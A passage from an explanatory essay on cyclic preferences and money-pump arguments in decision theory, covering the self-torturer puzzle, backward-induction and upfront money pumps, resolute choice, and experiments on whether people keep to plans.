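setting 0 with nothing ≻ setting 1,000 with $10 million ≻ setting 999 with $9.99 million ≻ … ≻ setting 1 with $10,000 ≻ setting 0 with nothing.

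The loop can be shorter. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) suggests that the self-torturer might prefer setting 51 to setting 4, and 103 to 51, because of the money, without preferring 103 to 4.

Whoever pays him isn't exploiting him in the usual sense, since they end up $10 million poorer. The arrangement would become a money pump if someone could sell him a return to 0. He would pay more than he had earned, and end up with no pain but less money than he started with. But he can also lose without completing the loop, if he goes far enough and can't return.

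Quinn thinks most of us are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and doesn't visibly change how we look, but very many bites do change it. He suggests the same may be true of smoking and lung cancer, and of pleasant idle moments and wasted lives.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has applied the puzzle to procrastination and environmental damage. A student who takes one more day off before starting her thesis gets a pleasant day, and the thesis is hardly worse for it. The same is true the next day. After a hundred days off, she has no time to write a decent thesis and would prefer to have taken none.

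Andreou argues that environmental damage can happen even without a conflict of interest. The usual explanation is that each polluter gets all the benefit of polluting but suffers only a small part of the harm. A farmer who owns both a field and the lake below it has no such conflict. But each extra bag of fertiliser improves her harvest and makes no visible difference to the water. If she decides about one bag at a time, she may kill the lake, even though she would have given up all the extra harvests to save it. A united community could ruin its lake in the same way.

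### Do these people really have cyclic preferences?

Critics reply that the self-torturer has misjudged some of his options. The pain at setting 1,000 is so bad that he would give up more than $10 million to be rid of it, which averages more than $10,000 for each of the thousand steps. At least one step must therefore harm him more than the payment makes up for, even though he can't feel the difference when he compares the settings before and after it. On this view, he should stop before that step, and his preferences only seem cyclic because he can't notice small differences.

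The free trials could help him notice some of them. If he can tell setting 40 from setting 0 but can't tell 39 from 0, then 39 and 40 must differ in some way that affects what he feels. The coffee drinker could likewise work out that one lump of sugar and two don't taste exactly the same, because he can tell one lump from three but can't tell two from three.

The argument about the average step assumes that the harm of the whole series is the sum of the harms of its steps. Someone who cares only about how two settings feel when compared directly need not accept this. For them, each step does no harm, but the whole series does a lot. Adding up the harms presupposes a consistent ranking behind their comparisons, which they seem to lack. The tie-breaking principle for the coffee drinker had a similar weakness.

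Money complicates the puzzle too. The first $10,000 might pay off a debt, while the nine-hundredth would hardly change his life. So he may be right to take some steps and wrong to take others, but this doesn't tell him where to stop. Nor does the word "painful", which has no sharp boundary. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman have written about the role of vagueness in the puzzle, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), which reported on a talk by Tenenbaum. He might choose a stopping point in advance, but he would still need to keep to it when offered the next $10,000.

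Procrastination may also have a simpler explanation: the student, like Laibson's consumer, may give extra weight to the current day. We could tell the two explanations apart by asking her, on a single day, to compare different total numbers of days off. If she prefers one day to none, two to one, and so on up to a hundred, but prefers none to a hundred, her preferences form a strict cycle. If she says that five is best, but on the sixth day wants another day off, her preferences have changed.

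If these people just overlook small harms, their losses belong with those of the gym members and don't count towards exposure. This may well be true of many smokers and late students. The self-torturer is harder to explain this way, because he knows from his free trials where the series leads and still has an understandable reason to take each step. Some participants in Tversky's experiment did seem to have cycles of this shape.

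### Which is likelier to cost people more?

If cyclic preferences do people much harm in ordinary life, it is probably through series of small choices. A hostile trader needs all the conditions of a money pump at once, while this kind of harm requires only that an option keeps coming up, that taking it brings a small benefit each time, and that the damage builds up and is hard to reverse. Choices about food, cigarettes, free afternoons and fertiliser all meet these conditions without anyone arranging it.

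The self-torturer also has more at stake than the victim of a money pump. An exploiter has to take his profit in payments small enough for his victim to accept, and the victim can stop when he notices that he is back where he started. The self-torturer never returns to a familiar position, so he doesn't get that warning, and by the time he feels that something is wrong, he can't go back.

Neither Quinn nor Andreou measured how often people suffer such losses, so this judgement rests on how few conditions the losses require. The best-documented losses, those of the gym members, didn't require cyclic preferences. Someone worried about losing money would do better to check their subscriptions than to guard against a money pump like the dean's three contracts. To avoid losses from cyclic preferences, they would need to watch the choices they make repeatedly and can't undo.

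## Does looking ahead protect someone with cyclic preferences?

The dean's recruit never looks ahead, but he could. Frederic Schick, quoted by Rabinowicz, writes that someone who sees what is in store for him "need not act as if he wore blinders". Looking ahead defeats the dean's scheme. Some money pumps work even against people who look ahead, but a real trader would find them much harder to run.

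### Working back from the last offer

Take the version in which the first two swaps are free and the recruit pays $20 for the last. He starts with contract A. The dean will offer him C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus $20, and will stop as soon as he refuses. Suppose the recruit knows all this in advance. He can then use backward induction, which means predicting his last choice, using that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the start:

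- If he ever holds B, he will pay $20 to get A, because he prefers A − $20 to B.
- If he holds C, taking B will therefore leave him with A − $20. He prefers C, so he will refuse.
- If he takes C now, he will therefore keep it. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

The recruit makes one swap, ends up with C and pays nothing. If the dean charges $20 for every swap, the recruit pays $20 for C and stops, having bought something he wanted. Rabinowicz shows that someone who reasons this way never ends up with something they like less than what they had at the start, however many options the loop has and however many rounds the exploiter plans.

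Making a plan doesn't protect someone unless they also predict their own later choices in this way. Gustafsson considers someone who looks over everything they could end up with, picks an acceptable result and pursues it without asking whether they will stop there. The recruit might plan to end up with B this way. He accepts C and then B, but the dean then offers him A for $20. He can no longer get A for free, and he prefers A − $20 to B, so he pays.

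The recruit also has to look ahead early enough. The student in Lichtenstein's interview didn't say he was losing money until after the second trade. If the recruit already holds B when he first understands the dean's plan, refusing to go on leaves him with B, which he likes less than A − $20, so by his own preferences he should pay the $20.

The dean could keep his plan secret, but a loss that depends on the victim's ignorance doesn't show that anything is wrong with the victim's preferences. People with orderly preferences also lose money to traders who know more than they do. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson therefore both look for a pump that works on someone who knows every offer in advance.

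### An exploiter who keeps asking

Rabinowicz's solution was to make the exploiter persistent. The dean now makes exactly three offers, but whenever the recruit refuses one, he repeats it.

The recruit will accept the last offer, because the dean always offers something he prefers to what he holds and nothing comes afterwards. Working back, he sees that he will accept the offer before that too. So if he accepts the first offer, he will go from A to C to B to A − $20. If he refuses it, he will have only two swaps left and will end up with B. He prefers A − $20 to B, so he accepts and loses $20. Refusing an offer now makes him finish one step earlier in the loop instead of letting him keep what he has, and he always prefers to be one step further on.

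Rabinowicz proves that a persistent exploiter can do this with loops of any length and for any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse a preference. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the recruit would go back to choosing perfectly after making a mistake. To see why he should accept the first offer, he has to predict what he would do after refusing it, and if accepting is the rational choice, refusing is a mistake.

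Gustafsson shows what can happen without this assumption. Suppose the recruit expects that if he accepted C, he would then irrationally turn down B twice and be stuck with C. If he refuses C at first, he expects to accept the next two offers and finish with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses the first offer. Accepting would then have been the mistake, and the only irrational choices he predicts are ones that he would make after it. His expectations are therefore consistent with his being rational as long as he makes no mistakes, and the dean gets nothing. (The recruit doesn't come out of it very well either, since he likes B less than the contract he started with.)

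Rabinowicz thought that someone who firmly believes they are rational could explain away a few mistakes as isolated slips. This is plausible when there are three offers, but less plausible when there are thirty.

### Paying the dean to stop

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed this weakness by reversing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the recruit again starts with A. The dean first offers to let him keep A for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers him B in exchange for A. If he refuses that too, the dean offers him C in exchange for A. The dean stops as soon as the recruit accepts an offer. If the recruit refuses all three, he keeps A for free.

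The table is easiest to follow from the bottom up:

| Offer | If he accepts | What he expects if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A for $20 | A − $20 | B | accepts |
| B for A | B | C | accepts |
| C for A | C | A | accepts |

If he still had A when offered C, he would accept, because he prefers C to A. So when offered B, he would be choosing between B now and C later, and he would take B because he prefers it to C. He likes A better than B, but he knows he wouldn't keep A. At the start, he is therefore choosing between A − $20 and B, and he pays the $20 at once because he prefers A − $20.

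In effect, he is paying the dean to stop before the offers get to B. He would pay up to the amount by which he prefers A to B. He could keep A without paying by refusing all three offers, but he would have to stick to a plan he expects to abandon when the dean offers him C. Gustafsson accepts that paying is the sensible choice for someone with these preferences, and blames the preferences for the loss.

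Each choice the recruit makes by backward induction ends the trading, so we never need to know what he would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the $20. The recruit would then reach the offer of B without having made a mistake, so he would still expect to choose rationally. If it were also rational to refuse B, he would reach the offer of C without a mistake and take it. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would not be rational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A − $20 to B, refusing to pay would not be rational either, which contradicts the supposition.

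The same proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. There, we would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A − $20, which takes two more choices. If accepting were itself a mistake, we couldn't rely on him to make those choices rationally. (Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid relying on people's rationality after a mistake, in a pump against those who are averse to ambiguity, which roughly means preferring known odds to unknown ones.)

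The Upfront Money Pump can take much larger sums. Suppose someone's cyclic preferences always survive a one-cent price difference, however much the options cost. An exploiter can then start by offering to let them keep A for $1,000,000.02, with B for $1,000,000.01 to follow, then C for $1,000,000, and so on down to C for one cent. By the same reasoning, the victim accepts the first offer. But the list contains more than 100 million offers, which would take over three years to read out at one per second. The recruit's preferences would also stop being cyclic long before the price reached a million dollars.

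### A pump without self-prediction

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* gives a money pump argument that doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. Mr Whippee will offer her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He will make each offer whether or not she accepts the others. If she accepts all three, she will again have a pint of each but will have lost the fee.

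Here is what she ends up with, depending on her answer to the first offer:

| What she does later | If she accepts strawberry for vanilla | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both other offers | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only chocolate for strawberry | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only vanilla for chocolate | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
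| Accepts neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting means giving up a pint of vanilla and the fee for a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry. She can therefore accept without predicting anything about herself, and the same is true of the other two offers. She can't escape the money pump, as the recruit might, by doubting that she would choose rationally later.

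Dougherty acknowledges that this works only on some people. Jones must prefer another pint of strawberry to another pint of vanilla however much of each she already has, and anyone who likes variety will not have that preference. Her choices must also be independent of one another. If refusing the first offer would lead her to refuse the others, she should compare accepting every offer with refusing every offer. She would have a pint of each either way, so she should refuse and save the fee. Dougherty thinks her choices are independent if she always follows her preferences and those preferences stay the same. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is enough, because one choice might make her less rational later on.

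John Cantwell proposed another pump that doesn't use backward induction. The recruit picks one of three pairs of contracts, then chooses a contract from that pair. The pairs are A for a fee or B for free; B for a fee or C for free; and C for a fee or A for free. Whichever pair he picks, he pays for a contract he could have had for free from another pair. But if he started with A, he may end up with C for a small fee, which he prefers to A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, who cite Arif Ahmed on this point, conclude that the pump isn't a suitable way to exploit anyone.

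Rabinowicz and Dougherty each ruled out a way of avoiding money pumps, but Ahmed offers a more general defence of people with cyclic preferences. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, his *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017) proposes an approach to sequential choice that makes them immune to the newer pumps. The paper appeared before Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published the Upfront Money Pump.

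Gustafsson discusses a rule he calls self-regulation, which would stop even that pump. Someone who follows it avoids, where possible, any option that could lead to a result they would never pick from a full list. The recruit would never pick A − $20 from a list that included A, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't answer the proof by contradiction. The recruit will go on to take B, which he likes less than the A − $20 he turned down. Gustafsson also constructs a pump with gambles in which every opening choice leads to a result that the victim wouldn't pick from the full list, so the rule doesn't help. In the simpler case, the rule does protect the recruit's money, although he ends up with a contract he likes less.

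### Which of these could a real trader run?

An exploiter has to know how his victim thinks as well as what he prefers:

| | Recruit who judges each offer as the last | Recruit who looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pump | loses $20 | gets C for free |
| Repeated offers | loses $20 | loses $20 if he trusts himself even after a mistake |
| Upfront Money Pump | gets C for free | loses $20 |

A recruit who doesn't look ahead will refuse to pay $20 for a contract he already has, refuse B because he prefers A, and then accept C. If the dean misjudges this recruit, the dean earns nothing and gives him a better contract.

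The standard pump is the one a real trader might try, because he only has to make one attractive offer at a time and keep quiet about the next. The repeated-offers and Upfront pumps work on a victim who looks ahead only if he knows the whole series of offers in advance and believes the trader will carry it out. Persistent salesmen are common, but they don't usually announce how many times they will ask, and without a known last offer the victim can't start backward induction.

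The Upfront Money Pump works only if the recruit believes that the dean will go on making offers after the recruit refuses to pay. But the dean would then have to offer B and C without charging for either, which would gain him nothing. If the recruit thinks about the dean's choices as carefully as his own, he may expect the dean to give up. He doesn't have to be certain of this to refuse. Suppose A is worth $100 more to him than B, and he sees a 10% chance that the dean would go through with the other offers. Refusing to pay then costs him about $10 on average, so he shouldn't pay $20 to avoid it.

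The dean could solve this by charging for every contract: A for $60, then B for $40, then C for $20. The recruit prefers A − $60 to B − $40, B − $40 to C − $20, and C − $20 to A, so he still accepts the first offer, and the dean now has a reason to continue if the recruit refuses. But the recruit must also believe that the dean will stop after taking the $60. The dean would have just earned $60 for nothing, so he has an obvious reason to come back with more offers, even though the recruit paid to avoid them.

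A real recruit could also end the offers by signing contract A on the spot or leaving the office. The dean can't charge more for ending them than the recruit's cheapest alternative would cost, which will often be nothing.

Dougherty's pump doesn't depend on trust, because Jones would accept each offer even if she knew nothing about the next. But people like Jones are hard to find, since most people with three pints of vanilla would rather have something else. People may care less about variety in shares or currencies, but those have public prices, and other traders would undercut Mr Whippee's fee.

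It therefore seems that a trader could run these pumps mainly where he can publish a list of offers and commit to it, as an experimenter might. None of the cases in the forum thread on real money pumps worked this way. A person who looks ahead probably has almost no exposure to hostile traders.

Looking ahead may do much less for the self-torturer. His offer comes back every week whether or not he accepted it the week before, like the persistent dean's. Suppose he knows there will be exactly 1,000 weeks. In the last week he will turn up the dial, because he gets $10,000 for a difference he can't feel. Working back, he finds that he will do the same every week. If he refuses once, he will end up at setting 999 with $9.99 million, and he would rather be at setting 1,000 with $10 million. So he can foresee the disaster and still have a reason to take the first step.

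This reasoning has the same weak point as Rabinowicz's pump, because it assumes that after one refusal he would go straight back to accepting. If he expects one refusal to lead to another, refusing in the first week might keep him at 0, which he prefers to setting 1,000 with all the money. That expectation is quite realistic for a student putting off her thesis, since working today may well make it easier to work tomorrow.

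## Does sticking to a plan protect someone with cyclic preferences?

The recruit wouldn't need to pay the dean to stop if he could count on himself to refuse every later offer. Refusing them because he had planned to would be an example of resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan one has adopted even where one would choose otherwise without it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

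Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, explain the idea with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man would most like to take a drug while it is harmless and then stop. He would rather never take it than become an addict, but he knows that once he starts, he will prefer to continue.

- If he is naive, he ignores this, starts taking the drug and becomes an addict.
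- If he is sophisticated, he predicts that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts.
- If he is resolute, he starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would rather go on.

Few doctors would advise him to try being resolute. But if he can do it, he gets the result he wanted most.

McClennen sees a person who sticks to a plan as making "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). Backward induction treats the later selves more like other players in a game, who will do whatever suits them when their turn comes. Jaffray says they might cooperate instead because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. The recruit's selves have even more in common than the drug user's, because the recruit's preferences never change. At every offer he would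 rather have A for free than A for $20.

### Three policies for dealing with the dean

Suppose the dean again charges $20 for each of the three swaps, and the recruit judges each offer as it comes, except that he follows one of these policies:

- **Never buy back what you gave up.** He pays $20 for C and another $20 for B, then refuses to buy A back. He ends up with B and has paid $40. By his own ranking, this is worse than the A he started with.
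- **Never accept anything you rank below an option you turned down.** He pays $20 for C, which means giving up A. He then refuses B, because he ranks it below A. He ends up with C and has paid $20, which he prefers to having A for free.
- **Keep A.** He refuses everything and pays nothing, but he misses the chance to get C for $20.

The rule against buying back keeps the recruit from going all the way round the loop, but it leaves him with B and $40 poorer, which he likes less than keeping A. If he also looks ahead, he sees that accepting the dean's first offer would lead to this outcome, so he refuses and pays nothing. He would have done better to look ahead without following the rule, because he would then have stopped at C.

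The policies also differ in the Upfront Money Pump, where the dean first asks for $20 to let him keep A, then offers B for A, then C for A:

| Policy | Three swaps at $20, judged one at a time | Three swaps at $20, looking ahead | Upfront Money Pump, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, $60 paid | C, $20 paid | A, $20 paid |
| Never buy back | B, $40 paid | A, nothing paid | A, $20 paid |
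| Nothing below what you turned down | C, $20 paid | C, $20 paid | A, nothing paid |
| Keep A | A, nothing paid | A, nothing paid | A, nothing paid |

The rule against buying back doesn't help in the Upfront Money Pump, because the recruit still has A when the dean asks for the money. The rule about options he has turned down does work, as we can see by starting from the last offer. If he has refused to pay $20 and refused B, he must also refuse C, because he prefers B to C. He then keeps A, although he prefers C to A. When the dean offers him B, he has already turned down A minus $20, which he prefers to B, so he must refuse B too. So at the start he expects to keep A if he refuses to pay, and he therefore refuses. The dean can't get around this by also charging for B and C, or by repeating his offers.

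Rules like this have come up in online discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post that disputes a common argument for expecting advanced AI systems to have coherent preferences. One could object that the rule is a patch, because someone with a fixed and orderly ranking doesn't need it. For them, anything worse than an option they turned down is also worse than what they kept. To get the same protection, the recruit has to remember every option he has ever refused, along with its price.

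The rule can also leave someone with no permitted choice. In John Cantwell's pump, the recruit first picks one of three pairs of contracts. If passing over a pair counts as turning down both contracts in it, the rule forbids both contracts in whichever pair he picks. For example, if he picks the pair of A for a fee or B for free, he ranks both below the free A in one of the other pairs. A plan works better here because he can decide to pick the pair that includes A for free and take it.

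The rule also works badly when he is unlucky. Suppose he has swapped A for C, and the university then abolishes the assistant professorship and offers him B or nothing. He ranks B below the A he gave up, so following the rule would leave him unemployed, whereas a sensible person would make an exception and take B.

### Is it rational to refuse C?

A policy can prevent a loss without being rational to follow. Gustafsson agrees that a recruit who refused every offer would escape the Upfront Money Pump, but he doesn't think a rational person with these preferences would refuse the last one. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the person still has. When the dean offers C, the recruit can have A or C, and he prefers C, so on that assumption his earlier refusal of B is irrelevant.

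The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to assume people have no memory. But the recruit can remember everything that happened and still think none of it gives him a reason to take the contract he likes less. The disagreement is about whether a past decision can give him such a reason.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute person keeps to a plan and rejects all of them as answers to the money-pump argument.

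The recruit might keep A even though he prefers C. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a person's preferences should already take account of everything they care about, so nothing is left to count in favour of A. A defender can reply that even while refusing C, the recruit is better off than if he had never made the plan, because without it he would have paid $20 for A. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that breaking it now would get the recruit C without costing him the $20.

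Both descriptions of the recruit's situation are correct. The defender compares whole plans, while Gustafsson compares the options left at each step. Someone who accepts McClennen's account of cooperation will think that judging each step separately gets the recruit into trouble, so Gustafsson's objection is unlikely to persuade them. But they have to accept that a rational person sometimes knowingly takes what he likes less, with nothing further to gain from it.

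Once the recruit has decided to keep A, he might come to prefer it to everything else the dean can offer, so that he is no longer tempted. Gustafsson says this reply concedes the argument, because someone who must drop his cyclic preferences to avoid being exploited seems to have had the wrong preferences. He also points out that the original problem doesn't include the option of deciding to change one's preferences. If we add it, we can also suppose that using it would be more trouble to the recruit than losing $20, in which case he would rather pay the dean.

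A defender might say that people often have no settled preference until they face a choice, so the recruit is only filling a gap. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank things in a certain way if one compared them, and someone can have that disposition before making the comparison. In any case, the recruit's preferences among the three contracts have no gaps to fill. Whoever is right, exploiters can take very little money from a person who drops a preference as soon as it gets expensive.

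**Removing one's own options.** On another account, a person who has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since deciding not to sign contract C doesn't take away the recruit's ability to sign it. People can sometimes tie their own hands, as Ulysses did when he had his crew bind him to the mast with rope so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Gustafsson again replies that a way to bind oneself is an additional option, which an exploiter's victim may not have or may find too burdensome. That answers the philosophical point, but in practice such options are common and often take little effort. The recruit could ask a colleague to deal with the dean for him.

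The recruit might want C more than A but also have a preference about his preferences, such as not wanting to be someone who gives in, and that preference might outweigh the first. Gustafsson replies that if it does, it belongs in the recruit's overall ranking, and we shouldn't have described him as preferring C.

**Caring about the history of one's choices.** This suggests a better version, in which the recruit also cares how he got each contract. He prefers C to A in general, but he prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it", so he refuses C without going against any preference.

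Gustafsson asks why someone would care about sticking to his plan at the last offer. The plan was meant to save $20, and by then he has saved it. To Gustafsson, it seems irrational to want to stick to a plan just because one made it, or to want, for its own sake, not to be pumped. When the recruit in the standard pump holds B and can buy A back, he can no longer keep A for free. If he refused to pay because he once had that chance, he would be basing his decision on a sunk cost.

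A defender can point out that the recruit has lost nothing yet at the start of the Upfront Money Pump, so he could refuse to pay the $20 simply because he hates being exploited. Gustafsson replies that after refusing, the recruit can no longer be exploited, so this dislike won't stop him from taking B when the dean offers it. The recruit therefore can't keep A for free, and he should treat that option as already lost when he decides whether to pay.

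This reply rules out only a dislike of being exploited. If the recruit cares about keeping his word to himself, then when the dean offers C, that will still matter to him. Gustafsson has to say that it shouldn't, and he acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, which would let people care about anything. He sets limits because if every difference in history could make two outcomes different, any series of choices could count as consistent, and a rule against cycles would forbid nothing. But that doesn't show that a rational person can't care about keeping their word to themselves, as plenty of people seem to.

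The recruit might also have reason to stick to his plan because, if he breaks it, he may find it harder to trust the next one he makes. Gustafsson's objection doesn't apply to this reason, since the damage would still be in the future when the dean offers C. The reason is weak in a single meeting with one dean, but strong for the student who keeps putting off her thesis.

The mildest version of sticking to a plan is to keep to it unless one prefers to break it. This can't help the recruit, who prefers C. It could help the coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring numbers of sugar lumps. Having paid to move from one lump to three, he plans to stay there and refuses the swaps that would take him back down. Gustafsson objects that swapping wouldn't be irrational, since the drinker doesn't prefer either cup. This seems right, but he keeps his money if he refuses the swaps, whether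 or not rationality requires him to.

Most of these objections are about whether the recruit's preferences are defensible, so even if they are right, he is still protected. Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable proves anyone irrational. We can likewise doubt that avoiding exploitation by being stubborn shows that a person's preferences make sense.

### How much would a later self give up?

Even if we allow the recruit to be resolute, he needs a plan, and his cyclic preferences don't tell him which one is best. He could get any of the three contracts for free in the Upfront Money Pump, but each time he would have to go against a preference once. To put invented figures on it, suppose he would pay up to $100 to have A rather than B, $100 to have B rather than C, and $300 to have C rather than A:

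| Contract he plans to get for free | What he must turn down | What he gives up at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, at the last offer | $300 |
| C | B, at the second offer | $100 |
| B | A for $20, at the first offer | $80 |

Jaffray looked for practical procedures for finding and following a plan. Comparing every possible plan at the outset quickly becomes unmanageable. Backward induction is much easier, but it leaves out the cooperation that resolute choice depends on. Jaffray was writing about people whose attitudes to uncertainty make them change their minds along the way, not people with cyclic preferences, but some of his ideas apply to both.

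His least demanding procedure, *justifiable choice*, requires each self to avoid steps that don't belong to any undominated plan. A plan is dominated if some other plan gives at least as much whatever happens, and more in at least one case. After ruling out those steps, the person uses backward induction on the rest and follows their preferences as usual. This protects them from money pumps. Any plan that includes paying a fee to get back to an earlier position is dominated, because they could refuse to pay and have the same opportunities while keeping the fee.

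In the Upfront Money Pump, the procedure forbids the recruit from paying $20 for a contract he could keep for free. It doesn't stop him from taking B at the next offer, so he escapes the pump but ends up with B, which he likes less than A minus $20.

Justifiable choice doesn't fully protect even the people Jaffray had in mind. However events turn out, their choices will match those of some good plan, but which plan may depend on whether a certain event happens. Jaffray constructs a case in which this mixture of plans is worse, whatever happens, than a single plan they could have followed throughout.

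He therefore describes a stronger form of cooperation. The person first finds several undominated plans by assigning various sets of probabilities to the possible events and working out the best plan for each set. They then work back from the last choices, considering at each step only continuations that belong to one of these plans. Each self still picks the continuation it likes best of these. The result is always undominated, but a self may have to accept something much worse than it could have had.

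Jaffray thinks it is unrealistic to expect unlimited sacrifice from any self. In his final version, each self accepts a plan only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best alternative that self could count on. Cooperation fails if every good plan is unacceptable to at least one self.

We can't apply Jaffray's limit to the recruit exactly as stated, because it requires a single scale of value, which someone with cyclic preferences doesn't have. But we can use what he would pay for each swap instead. If he is willing to give up at most $50 to follow a plan, none of the plans in the table is acceptable to all of his selves, and he pays the dean $20. This is less foolish than it may look, because each plan would require him to give up at least $80, by his own valuation at the time, to avoid a $20 fee.

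Even a modest ability to stick to a plan reduces how much someone can lose, because higher fees are easier to refuse. If the dean asked for $60, the recruit would give up only $40 by choosing B instead, since A minus $60 is worth only $40 more to him than B. If he is willing to give up $50 to stick to his plan, the dean can charge him only a little under $50, half of what the dean could get from someone who never goes against a preference.

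Sticking to a plan does little to protect the self-torturer. Wherever he plans to stop, he will have to turn down $10,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel, and again every week after that. If he is willing to give up only $5,000 to keep to his plan, he won't stick to any stopping point.

### Do people keep to their plans?

Economists have tested whether people keep to their plans, though not with cyclic preferences. The experiments with gambles use the common ratio effect. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so according to expected utility theory, people should choose the same way both times.

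This becomes a planning problem when the choice comes in two stages. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they can take £30 or an 80% chance of £50. Beforehand, they would prefer to plan on the gamble, because it gives them a 20% chance of £50 overall instead of a 25% chance of £30. If they reach the second stage, they would rather take the £30.

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested choices of this kind with real payments. They found violations of what they call timing independence, roughly the principle that it shouldn't matter whether people choose before or after a chance event. This suggests that at least some people would depart from their plans. But different groups faced different versions of the problem, so the experiment couldn't show how many individuals were resolute.

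Hey and Lotito tried to find out by giving 50 students at the University of York 12 problems each. In one of them, the students could enter the two-stage gamble above or take a safer alternative at the start, which paid £31 with a chance of 25% and £1 otherwise. Consider someone who likes the 20% chance of £50 best, then this alternative, then the 25% chance of £30:

- If they are naive, they enter the gamble planning to go for the £50, but take the £30 if they reach the second stage. Whatever happens, they end up with £1 less than the alternative would have paid.
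- If they are sophisticated, they foresee this and take the alternative.
- If they are resolute, they enter the gamble and go for the £50.

The naive person's loss resembles a money pump, because they could have had an extra pound for certain. But they prefer one gamble before a chance event and another after it, which isn't a strict cycle.

Besides making choices, the students bid for the right to play each problem, which gave Hey and Lotito 24 observations per person. They checked whether a naive, a resolute or a sophisticated model fitted each student best. The naive model fitted 25 students best, the resolute model 20 and the sophisticated model 5. The distinction does not apply to people who obey expected utility theory, because their plans and later choices do not conflict. Among the 28 students who clearly departed from the theory, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

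The labels are uncertain for some students. For one, the naive model had a probability of 63% and the sophisticated model 31%. The students also had 15 minutes to study and practise each set of four problems before bidding. Hey and Lotito suspect that this gave them time to work out a plan and see the point of keeping to it.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 71 people in Rome a simpler task. Each participant divided €40 between Left and Right. The computer then picked one side at random, with known probabilities, and the participant lost the money on the other side. The participant divided what remained between a new Left and Right, and the computer picked again. Each participant did this 27 times with different probabilities, and the researchers paid them for one of those problems, chosen at random.

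Hey and Panaccione calculated how different types of people with the same assumed preferences would divide money if Left had a 60% chance at every stage. A resolute person puts €25.55 on Left at first and, if Left comes up, puts €18.33 of it on Left again. A naive person also starts with €25.55 but then reconsiders and splits it evenly. A sophisticated person, who expects to split evenly later, puts only €20 on Left at first. The experiment also included a fourth type, the myopic person, who treats the first division as if it were the last.

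| | Hey and Lotito | Hey and Panaccione |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 71 |
| Resolute | 40% | 55% |
| Sophisticated | 10% | 23% |
| Naive | 50% | 13% |
| Myopic | not tested | 10% |

(Hey and Panaccione swap the figures for the naive and the myopic in their conclusion, but the two groups are small either way.)

One type fitted significantly better than all the others for only 36 of the 71 people in Rome, and 61% of those 36 were resolute. Among the 35 people who clearly departed from expected utility theory, the resolute model fitted best for 24, or 69%. When the researchers tested their method on simulated people, it misclassified 12% of the myopic ones as resolute, too few to change the overall result. The researchers were surprised to find so many resolute people, since the task presented the choices one at a time and didn't ask anyone to state a plan.

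Perhaps half of the participants in these experiments chose as if they were keeping to a plan. This is encouraging for people who want to protect themselves from exploiters, but the experiments made sticking to a plan easy. The second choice came soon after the first, and nobody tried to talk participants out of their plans. Some of those labelled resolute may never have felt tempted, because they were following what they had worked out a minute earlier. The recruit, by contrast, has to refuse a contract he wants while the dean is offering it to him.

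The experiments also provide little evidence about plans that people must keep for months or years. The gym members who bought monthly contracts probably went less often than they had intended, even though nobody was trying to stop them.

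## If money pumps are rare, does the argument against cyclic preferences still work?

Real money pumps seem to be very rare, and people can escape most of them by looking ahead or walking away. The objection that cyclic preferences lose people money is therefore weak. But many philosophers who use the money-pump argument think the mere possibility of a loss shows that something is wrong with a person's preferences. If they are right, the rarity of money pumps doesn't weaken their argument.

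### A warning or a diagnosis

On the *prudential* reading, cyclic preferences are bad because of what they cost. The argument then matters more where people are more likely to be exploited, just as a warning about pickpockets matters more in some cities than in others. If an eccentric paid $100 to everyone with cyclic preferences, it would be prudent to have them.

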